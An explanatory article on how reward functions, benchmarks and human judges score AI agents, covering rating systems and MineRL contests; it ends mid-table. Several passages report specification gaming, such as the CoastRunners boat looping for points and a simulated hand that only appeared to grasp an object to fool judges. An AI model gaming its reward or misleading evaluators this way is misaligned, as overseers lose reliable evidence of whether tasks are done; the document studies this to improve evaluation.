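# Human-Judged Competitions and Reward-Based Benchmarks as Drivers of Progress in AI Alignment

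## What a reward function, a benchmark and a human judgment each measure

A reward-based benchmark scores an AI system with a program written in advance, which might count points in a video game or measure how far a simulated robot has walked. In a human-judged competition, people watch or read what the systems produce and decide which did better. Most tests of AI agents (systems that take many actions in a row, in a game or in the world) are reward-based. Alignment researchers are particularly interested in human judging because alignment concerns goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a program.

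"Alignment" has many definitions, but here it has the narrow meaning that a system does what its designers intend. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest in the video game Minecraft to pursue this goal "even when the intent cannot be easily formalized". The definition leaves open whether the designers' intentions are good and whose intentions count when people disagree. Shah and colleagues concede that learning from people only ever matches some particular person's view.

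### Reward functions and how they go wrong

In reinforcement learning, the method behind most game-playing agents, the agent receives an observation at each step, such as the current screen, and sends back an action. It then receives a number, the reward, computed by a program called the reward function. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gets no other statement of what the task is for, so the reward function defines the goal even when it contains mistakes.

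The standard example of a faulty reward function comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

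Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

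Whether specification gaming counts as a failure depends on the researcher's goal. Krakovna and colleagues regard it as a good sign when the goal is to test a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a clever way to get what the formula rewards. It is a problem when the goal is to have the blocks stacked, and it can get worse as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm will find loopholes that a weak one misses.

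Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a measure stops being a good guide to what people care about once they start optimising it. In CoastRunners, points were a decent guide to racing skill as long as the players were trying to win races.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a true reward function and a designer's proxy for it "unhackable" if raising the total reward under the proxy can never lower the total under the true function. The paper proves that, over the set of all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, no pair is unhackable unless one of the functions is constant or both rank every behaviour identically. With any other pair, some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens. Useful unhackable pairs exist if the agent can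 choose only from a finite list of behaviours.

Shah and colleagues attribute the problem to reinforcement learning's use of the reward function as the single source of truth about the right behaviour in every possible situation. They would rather treat it as one piece of evidence about what the designers want, alongside demonstrations (recordings of a person doing the task), comparisons between behaviours, and other kinds of information from people. They call training methods that use such evidence "learning from human feedback".

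### Benchmarks, competitions and what a score supports

A benchmark is a test that many groups can run on their own systems to compare results. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World* gives a widely used definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which together represent some task or ability. For agents, an environment such as a game replaces the dataset, and the environment's reward function usually also serves as the metric.

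*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines a competition as a task with an objective evaluation function that independent teams attempt in parallel during a fixed period. Human-judged contests have teams, a deadline and a ranking, but they fit this definition awkwardly because a panel of judges is hardly an objective function. Orr and Kang (2024) apply the looser idea of a sport to machine learning as a whole. In a sport, participants compete for recognition under a standard set of rules, which covers both human-judged contests and those with an objective evaluation function.

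*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score on its own measures performance on one concrete problem with one set of data, and that any larger claim needs extra assumptions. The paper writes this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M together with assumptions A supports the inference I. It focuses on prediction tasks such as image classification, but the scheme also fits the boat race. The measurement, a score 20% above human players, was correct, but inferring from it that the agent races well would have required assuming that points reflect the goal of finishing the race. That assumption was false, and OpenAI reports having made it when it put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for racing games.

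Using human judges assumes that they notice what matters and want what the designers want. This requires much less foresight than writing a reward function, because a judge who sees a boat circling in a lagoon will mark it down even if nobody anticipated that behavior. But judges miss things too. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp it. Shah and colleagues accept that their raters might overweight unimportant features, but say this doesn't much matter within the contest because entrants should be aiming at how the raters will judge. That is a fair rule for a contest, but it makes the score a measure of the raters' opinion by definition, so anyone who wants to use it as evidence about alignment has to give separate reasons to trust the raters.

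### Who trains the agent and who scores it

The phrase "human-feedback benchmark" conflates what information an agent learns from with who grades it after training. People can provide the information, do the grading, do both or do neither.

In the boat race, the game's points both trained the agent and graded it, so human judgment played no part in either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human judgment only in training. Its agents learned to play Atari video games without access to the game score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model, trained on these choices to predict which behaviour people prefer, supplied the agents' rewards. The researchers then graded the agents with the hidden game score. This gives a clear number, but it requires a task that already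 has a reward function. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be of practical use where no such function exists and people have to judge the result.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google's engineers first trained a translation system in the ordinary way, then used reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference translation. People fluent in both languages rated the output from 0 ("completely nonsense") to 6 (perfect). For English to French, the extra training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. This is weak evidence that the extra training did harm, because the BLEU gain was small and the raters saw only 500 sentences. The engineers list both points as possible explanations for the result, along with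 a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. They left reinforcement learning out of their later tests on Google's production data.

BASALT, the Minecraft contest, describes each task in a paragraph of English and provides no reward function. The organisers supply human demonstrations for agents to learn from, and human raters decide which agent did better.

| | A program scores the agent | People score the agent |
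|---|---|---|
| **A formula supplies the training signal** | CoastRunners: game points train the boat and grade it | Google's translation system: BLEU supplies the reward, bilingual raters grade the output |
| **People supply the training signal** | Atari agents: human comparisons train them, the hidden game score grades them | BASALT: human demonstrations and other feedback for training, human raters for grading |

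The categories overlap a little. BASALT's rules allow almost any method, including programming an agent by hand, so the contest fixes only how agents are judged. Its sister contest, MineRL Diamond, supplies both a reward function and human demonstrations, and scores agents by formula.

In the two mixed cells, the grade comes from a different source than the training signal, so it can expose a gap between them. Because people rather than the reward formula did the grading, Google found that its reward had stopped tracking quality. In the boat race, the score kept going up, and people found the problem by looking at what the boat was doing. BASALT has a milder version of the same weakness, since an agent that learns to please human raters is then graded by human raters, and their blind spots may affect both stages.

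### From comparisons to ratings

Judges can give marks directly, as Google's raters did, and each mark can have a written definition. For example, a 4 meant that the sentence kept most of the original meaning but might have grammar mistakes. Many human-judged contests instead use pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or calls a draw. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning their preferences. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), who built the *BEDD* dataset from the BASALT contests, ask how a judge would mark an agent that had only partly completed its task without another agent to compare it with.

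A pile of comparisons isn't yet a ranking. Competitors face different opponents, some pairs never meet, and a win over a strong opponent should count for more. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Record each comparison as a pair of names and an outcome y, which is 1 if the first competitor won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a draw.
2. Suppose that each competitor has a strength, a positive number, and that the strengths of any two competitors fix the probability that one beats the other.
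3. Find the strengths that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.
4. Convert the strengths to a convenient scale.

For step 2 the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

It is often easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, u = ln a. The same formula then reads

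P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

so only the difference between the two log-strengths matters.

Step 3 finds the values of u that maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of y·ln P + (1 − y)·ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that the first competitor wins. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which ranks language models this way, subtracts a small penalty for large values of u. Without a penalty or similar constraint, a competitor that never lost would get an infinite rating.

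For step 4, most leaderboards use the scale of the Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo developed for rating chess players:

Elo rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × u

Suppose judges compare A with B 100 times and prefer A 75 times. The best-fitting strengths satisfy a / (a + b) = 0.75, so a = 3b. The difference in log-strength is ln 3, about 1.099, and multiplying by 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, gives an Elo gap of about 191 points. If A and B are the only competitors and their ratings average 1500, A is rated about 1595 and B about 1405.

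If judges also prefer B to a third competitor, C, 75% of the time, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 9:3:1. The model then predicts that A beats C 9 times in 10, a gap of 382 points, although nobody has compared A with C. With 17 competitors, the model describes all 136 possible pairs with only 16 free numbers.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is limited by requiring one consistent order from best to worst. Preferences can run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time and over equally many comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. Readers could not detect this error from the published ratings alone.

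The Bradley–Terry formula can turn human choices into a training goal for an agent as well as a leaderboard ranking. Christiano and colleagues used it to fit their reward model, with a clip's total predicted reward in place of u. They compare this to Elo, because the difference in predicted reward between two clips estimates the chance that a person will choose one over the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people keep making some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

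### Elo's running update and TrueSkill's uncertainty

Elo's original system predates cheap computing and doesn't fit all the results at once. It adjusts two ratings after every game. The expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the game A's rating changes by K × (result − E_A), where the result is 1, 0.5 or 0 and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) uses K = 32. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

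The formula for E_A is the Bradley–Terry probability written on the Elo scale. In the example above, A leads B by 191 points, so E_A is 0.75. A gains 8 points for each win and loses 24 for each loss, so three wins and a loss leave its rating where it started. With repeated updates, the gap settles roughly around the value that Bradley–Terry would give directly.

An Elo rating settles only roughly, because it depends on the order of the games. Suppose two competitors start at 1500 and win one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1516, then loses about 17.5 points and finishes at about 1498.5, three points behind an opponent with an identical record. This makes sense for chess players, because people improve and recent games carry more information, but a finished AI model doesn't change between votes. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for AI answers to scientific questions, cites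 this sensitivity to order as its reason for fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. Its leaderboard, like many others, still uses the word Elo.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service, describes each competitor's skill with a mean μ, the best estimate, and an uncertainty σ. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* starts every newcomer at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. It treats a competitor's performance in each match as skill plus random noise. Performances within a set margin of each other count as a draw; otherwise the higher one wins. After the match, the system uses Bayes' rule to update both competitors' means and usually reduces both uncertainties. The public leaderboard shows μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate of skill that starts at zero.

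If one newcomer beats another in a model without draws, the winner's mean rises to about 29.2, the loser's falls to about 20.8, and both uncertainties drop to about 7.2. The leaderboard would show scores of 7.6 and −0.8. If the newcomer instead beats a veteran with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 1, the newcomer's mean rises by about 5.4 and the veteran's falls by less than 0.1, because the veteran's rating is already based on plenty of evidence. Elo with a fixed K would move both ratings by the same amount.

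Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on test data from the video game Halo 2. In one-on-one games, TrueSkill put the two players in the wrong order 32.4% of the time, against 33.2% for Elo. Elo did slightly better in small team games. TrueSkill did much better when each system had to predict the one-on-one games that the other had rated most even, getting 30.8% wrong against Elo's 40.6%.

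Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill for BASALT partly because Elo supplies no estimate of uncertainty. That is true of Elo's running update, but a Bradley–Terry leaderboard can estimate uncertainty by resampling the votes. *SciArena* refits its ratings on 100 random resamplings and reports how much they vary. TrueSkill's more distinctive benefit for a small contest is that organisers can use σ, its measure of uncertainty in each rating, to decide which pair to show the judges next. Shah and colleagues planned to pick matches by how much information they would add.

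σ measures uncertainty about which competitor the judges prefer, so it will be small if a thousand judges fall for the same trick.

### Why a rating means nothing outside its group

Adding 100 points to every Elo rating in a set leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between ratings. The new ratings fit the votes exactly as well as the old ones, so no number of votes can determine where the scale should sit. In terms of strengths, adding 100 points multiplies each one by 10^(100/400), about 1.78, and the factor cancels: 1.78a / (1.78a + 1.78b) = a / (a + b). The 1500 in the conversion formula is a convention, and A and B from the example could equally well be rated 3191 and 3000. A reward model's predicted rewards can be shifted in the same way, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of zero before training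 on them.

Because ratings depend on the group of competitors, ratings of 1600 on one leaderboard and 1500 on another don't show which system is better unless the two groups share some competitors. A contest in which every entrant fails will still produce a winner with a high rating. BASALT's scoring plan makes scores depend even more on the group, because it rescales each task's ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before combining them. A team's final score can therefore change when a weak rival enters, even if the team's agent stays the same.

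Losing the absolute scale may matter less than it seems. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that in image classification, model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not. That evidence comes from tests with known right answers, however, and the article also warns that on benchmarks combining many language tasks, adding weak models can change the order of the top models.

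The practical remedy is to add competitors of known quality to the group. Milani and colleagues included two expert human players and an agent that acts at random, so readers can see how far each entry is from competent play and from no skill.

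## Atari games and simulated robots as tests of learning from human feedback

Researchers usually test algorithms for learning from human feedback on tasks that already have a reward function. Most of these tasks are either Atari video games, where the reward comes from the game score, or simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the reward is a formula over positions and speeds. The test goes like this:

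1. Choose a task with a reward function.
2. Hide the reward from the agent.
3. Give the agent feedback instead, such as demonstrations or pairwise comparisons. The feedback can come from people or from a program that simulates them by looking up the hidden reward.
4. Train the agent on the feedback.
5. Run the trained agent, add up the hidden reward it collects, and compare the total with that of an agent that trained on the reward directly.

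If the two totals are close, researchers conclude that the feedback conveyed the goal. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, this inference needs the extra assumption that the agent had no other way to get a high score. That assumption is false for many of the standard tasks.

### The 2017 experiment

Earlier researchers had trained agents on people's preferences, but on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to eight MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games. Their system kept collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model while the agent trained. It fitted three copies of the model to different samples of the comparisons and showed contractors the pairs of clips on which the copies' predictions differed most. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

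The researchers also trained some agents by ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward, and others on comparisons from a "synthetic oracle", a program that always picks the clip with more hidden reward.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons the agents did slightly better than that baseline, perhaps because the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human comparisons were clearly more useful, apparently because the contractors' instructions gave priority to standing upright.

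The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. The contractors gave 5,500 comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while an agent that explores at random rarely passes one.

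The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks, so small differences mean little. The main finding, that a few hours of comparisons could replace a reward function on most of these tasks, is still solid.

The hidden score in the same experiment also made a training failure obvious. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. For behaviours with no reward function, such as a backflip that took 900 comparisons to teach, the researchers could only publish videos.

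Christiano and colleagues removed the clues they found that could reveal a task's goal to the agent. The standard robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, so they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they blacked out the on-screen score and stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended.

### A constant reward on Hopper

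In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how much information an episode's ending can reveal. They studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a demonstrator's, and the agent gets more reward the more closely its behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. A common choice of reward is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator.

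The researchers fixed D at 0.5, so the agent received the same reward, ln 2 (about 0.69), for every action. It also saw no demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward as fast as possible, it still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of expert performance and more than behavioural cloning scored with demonstrations.

The explanation is that a constant reward c, collected for T steps with discount γ, adds up to

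c × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

which grows with T whenever c is positive. With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls after 20 steps collects about 12.6, and one that stays up for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects about 69. Training therefore teaches the robot not to fall. Hopper's real reward function happens to include a bonus of one point for each step upright, so a robot that merely stands there gets about 1,000 points. Shah, in *Alignment Newsletter*, describes the agent in just those terms, as one trained to stand still.

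A researcher who had trained a discriminator on real demonstrations and seen a similar score could easily have credited the discriminator, even though any positive reward would have been enough.

The same bias does harm when the agent ought to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent might instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. For this agent, a perfect discriminator gives a reward of ln 2 for each move from 1 to 2, ln 3 for reaching the goal and nothing for going back. With γ = 0.99, the detour earns about 2.44, more than the 1.78 for the direct route. On simulated robot-arm tasks that reward speed, an agent with this reward function failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

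Their fix is to treat the time after an episode ends as a separate state with a learned reward. The discriminator can then detect whether demonstrators end their episodes early or late. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues later tested this on a larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). In half of their ten tasks, episodes tend to last longer when the agent behaves well. Without the fix, the always-positive reward did much better than the other rewards on those tasks, but the advantage disappeared once the fix was added.

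### Curiosity on Atari

Hiding when a game ends can still leave other clues about how to score. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games without the game's reward or any signal that a game had ended. The only reward was "curiosity", the error in the agent's prediction of what would happen next. With the better of two ways of encoding the screen, the agents outscored a random player in 75% of the games.

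Breakout shows why. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so an agent that seeks out prediction errors keeps knocking out bricks and scores points along the way. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well, so it avoids dying even though nothing penalises death. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and points often coincide because game designers are good at leading players through a game by showing them new things.

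Beating a random player is a weak test. In some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the reward, but in Atlantis and Ice Hockey some did worse than random. Christiano and colleagues gave their agents no curiosity bonus, so curiosity doesn't explain their scores. But the result does weaken the case for using such games to test whether an algorithm can work out what a person wants, because they leave so little to work out. As Shah puts it, in Pong you either hit the ball back or you die. Shah and colleagues cite both the curiosity result and the Hopper result as reasons for moving to Minecraft.

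### Wrong rewards on recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. Researchers who work on learning from feedback like this setting because people can compare recorded clips without anyone running a half-trained robot. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether the standard recordings, a collection called D4RL, are any use for the purpose. They replaced every reward in the data with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained as usual. These are some of their results, all measured with the true reward:

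| Dataset | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the average reward | Trained on zero reward | Random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recordings of a mediocre agent | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, recordings of a mediocre agent | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On 12 of the 17 datasets, losing the true reward lowered the score by less than 20% of the gap between the true-reward score and the score of the worst uninformative alternative. A good score on those datasets therefore gives almost no information about a learned reward function. The mazes are different because the recordings show a ball rolling to random places, so nothing in the data indicates which place matters.

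Shin and colleagues explain the result by imitation. Many offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour. When every reward is zero, the algorithm in the table becomes plain behavioural cloning, which performs well if the recordings are good.

Imitation can't be the full explanation, however. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random, or the negative of the true reward. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, these agents beat behavioural cloning, and sometimes agents trained on the true reward.

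Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic. They treat any situation missing from the recordings as bad, so the agent learns to stay where it has data for as long as it can. Second, the recordings are biased towards good behaviour, because an episode stops when the robot falls and the long recordings are therefore the good ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a key and some lava. Recordings that touch the lava stop early, while those that reach the key can continue there forever. An agent that tries to remain within the data ends up at the key, even when its reward function penalises the key and rewards touching lava.

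HalfCheetah is a useful test of this explanation because all its recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. In most cases, agents trained on the wrong rewards at best reproduced the recorded behaviour. The true reward also mattered more on datasets that mix recordings from many different agents, because an agent can stay within such data in many ways, most of them poor.

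Shin and colleagues' remedy is to keep only the datasets where the reward matters and to add new tasks. In one, people's comparisons teach an agent to circle an open maze, although no recording contains a full circle. Li and colleagues would instead have researchers train with wrong rewards as a control. If J* is the best achievable score and J_wrong is the lowest score among the agents with zero, random and negated rewards, they measure a dataset's bias as

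J* / (J* − J_wrong)

The bias is 5 when J* = 100 and J_wrong = 80. It falls to 1.1 when J_wrong = 10, so a high score in the second case is much better evidence that the algorithm used the reward.

### Tuning settings on the hidden reward

Researchers can usually see the reward even when it is hidden from the agent. Before training, they must choose the learning algorithm's settings, such as how large a change to make after each batch of data. The easy way to choose is to train many agents with different settings and keep the settings that score best on the hidden reward. *Alignment Newsletter* warns that this probably makes algorithms for learning from feedback look better than they are.

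*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) describes a typical procedure in which a search program tried many combinations of settings for each algorithm. It evaluated each agent ten times during training and kept the highest average reward, so it used the hidden reward to choose both the settings and when to stop training. Behavioural-cloning methods did about equally well under other settings. Tuning may therefore inflate some algorithms' scores more than others', which would also distort the ranking.

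Someone who needs human feedback because no reward function exists can't do any of this. The work of Orsini and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the advantage. They report the performance a researcher could expect after trying about 13 random combinations of settings, and they score each trained agent over 500 episodes. To choose the same way, a user with no reward function would have to judge 6,500 episodes by eye, more than the 5,500 judgments Christiano's contractors gave to train an agent on an Atari game.

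Christiano and colleagues used settings that already worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only one. This is closer to what a real user could do than extensive tuning would be, although other researchers had found those settings on tasks with visible rewards.

Researchers can also choose which version of an agent to keep without using the true reward, which they call blind model selection. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) divides the learned reward the agent collects by the demonstrator's, in the hope that errors in the learned reward will cancel out. The paper concedes that a learned reward can be good enough to train an agent but still be a poor guide to which version to keep.

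### Demonstrations from machines and from people

Many imitation benchmarks use recordings of an agent trained on the true reward instead of human demonstrations. This takes little effort and supplies as many near-perfect demonstrations as researchers want.

Orsini and colleagues tested whether demonstrations from trained agents are a fair substitute for human ones. They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, they had demonstrations from both a person and a trained agent, and the best design depended on which they used. A reward function that could be positive or negative worked best with machine demonstrations, while −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, worked best with human ones. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the situations generally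 helped with machine demonstrations and hurt with human ones.

People pause to think, so in the same situation they sometimes act and sometimes do nothing, and their next action can depend on more than what is currently on the screen. In these recordings, people also decided when they had finished, while the agent always had to run for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. The reward function that performed best with machine demonstrations corresponds to an unlimited penalty for doing something the demonstrator never did, while the one that performed best with human demonstrations corresponds to a limited penalty. Orsini and colleagues suspect the limited penalty is more forgiving when the agent cannot copy the demonstrator exactly.

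They also point out that the hidden reward didn't quite match what the people were aiming for. The door task gives the most reward when the door is fully open, and a person may stop slightly before that. Two tasks are enough to show that a ranking of algorithms on machine demonstrations may not hold for human ones, but too few for general conclusions about which design is best for human data.

### What a fixed score does well

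Researchers found most of these problems by using fixed scores. The constant-reward agent on Hopper is informative because expert scores on that task are well known, and Li and colleagues could run thousands of wrong-reward controls because each one needed only computing time. Orsini and colleagues' study needed around 250 million scored episodes, at 500 per agent. Watching each episode for ten seconds would take one person about 80 years without a break.

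A fixed score is also exact and repeatable. Anyone with the same agent, simulator and random seed should get the same number, while Shah and colleagues expect a second round of human judging to give similar but not identical results. A fixed score can also reveal when an agent looks good to its judges without doing the task, like the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

Scores from different years are less comparable than they seem. Hopper appears in papers from 2017 to 2026, but it has several versions, so two papers that report a Hopper score may have run different tests. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared different kinds of algorithms on these versions and found that conclusions from one version did not hold for another.

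### The practice in 2025 and 2026

The hidden-reward test is still in regular use. *RIZE* (2025) evaluates a new imitation method on the MuJoCo robots and compares the method's settings on Ant. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of simulated feedback (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops) on standard control tasks. It also includes a test in altered versions of the environment, which is sensible because behaviour that depends on quirks of the original task should fail when the task changes.

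Some researchers deliberately add flaws to the simulated teachers that stand in for people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a set of flawed teachers from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. One gives too much weight to the end of a clip, one makes random mistakes, one skips uninformative clips, and one declares a tie when two clips are close. These teachers are more realistic than a perfect oracle, but they make only the kinds of mistakes that a programmer anticipated.

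Others add a small check with real people. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers make 400 comparisons on a single task, opening a window with a robot arm. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it "only as a soft reference", which weakens the check because a volunteer could pick the higher number. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) instead centres on real-time feedback from 50 evaluators on three tasks. It reports results for all 50 and separately for the 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests, and compares the learned rewards with expert-designed ones.

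*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted and human teachers directly. Across seven datasets, the average score was 78.6 with scripted comparisons and 75.5 with human ones, and two Walker2d datasets account for all of the drop. The small gap is reassuring about scripted teachers only where the comparisons affect the score. They may matter little on the dataset that combines mediocre and expert recordings of Hopper, where Shin and colleagues, using a different algorithm, had scored 616 points with a constant reward and 623 with the true one. The 2026 paper reports a score of 109.3 on that dataset with human comparisons and 105.7 with scripted ones. Without the wrong-reward controls that Li and colleagues propose, we cannot tell how much either of these scores depends on the comparisons.

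## The MineRL Diamond competition: a fixed score in Minecraft

The MineRL Diamond competition ran from 2019 to 2021 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Entrants trained agents to find a diamond in Minecraft, and a program scored them. The first BASALT contest ran alongside the 2021 edition and used the same game and software, so the diamond contest is the closest available comparison for BASALT's human judging. Agents are also less likely to score by accident here than in the robot tasks. An agent that only stays alive gets about a third of an expert's score on Hopper, but no points in the diamond contest.

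### The chain of items and the reward schedule

Minecraft generates a world of blocks that players can dig up, carry and build with. A player who wants a diamond first hits a tree to collect logs, then turns the logs into planks, sticks and a crafting table, and uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone, which the player makes into a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the player smelts into ingots in the furnace and uses to make an iron pickaxe. The iron pickaxe can mine diamonds, which exist in only a small part of the world.

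*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes the final edition. The agent starts with no items at a random place in a random world. It sees a 64 × 64 pixel image and a list of the items it carries, and chooses an action 20 times per second. An episode ends when the agent finds a diamond, dies, or reaches 18,000 steps (15 minutes). Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond in the ordinary game, but the contest replaced the crafting menus with a single action per item.

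The agent earns these rewards, each at most once per episode:

| Reward for each item | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | Log |
| 2 | Planks |
| 4 | Stick, crafting table |
| 8 | Wooden pickaxe |
| 16 | Stone |
| 32 | Furnace, stone pickaxe |
| 64 | Iron ore |
| 128 | Iron ingot |
| 256 | Iron pickaxe |
| 1,024 | Diamond |

An agent earns nothing for a second log, so it can't collect points in a loop as the boat did in CoastRunners. A perfect run earns 1,571 points, of which 547 come before the diamond. A team's score is its agent's average over 100 episodes.

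Kanervisto and colleagues explain that the steep schedule is meant to prevent specification gaming by favouring agents that get close to a diamond over agents that reliably collect the early items. The schedule also makes an average score hard to interpret. An agent that always got as far as the stone pickaxe would average 99, while one that found a diamond in 6 episodes out of 100 and scored nothing in the rest would average 94.

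### Limits on play and on game knowledge

The organisers cared about how agents learned as well as whether they found diamonds. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) worried that reinforcement learning needed so much practice that few researchers had the resources to work on it. They wanted algorithms that use human demonstrations to learn from far less play.

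The contest therefore capped training at 8 million steps, about 110 hours of play or 444 full-length episodes. It also limited computing time to six days in 2019 and four days afterwards. In 2021 each team got one Nvidia K80, an old graphics processor.

In exchange, the organisers supplied more than 60 million recorded steps of human play, about 830 hours, from volunteers who agreed to be recorded on a public Minecraft server. The recordings cover the diamond task and several easier ones, such as chopping trees. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the recordings helped on the tree task, where people collect the maximum of 64 logs. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms collected fewer than 4, no better than random actions, while behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded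 play, collected about 44.

These limits would have meant little if entrants could program the solution by hand. A script can craft a pickaxe with one if-then rule, and this teaches researchers nothing about learning. The 2020 rules therefore banned most uses of game knowledge, with examples to show where the line fell:

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
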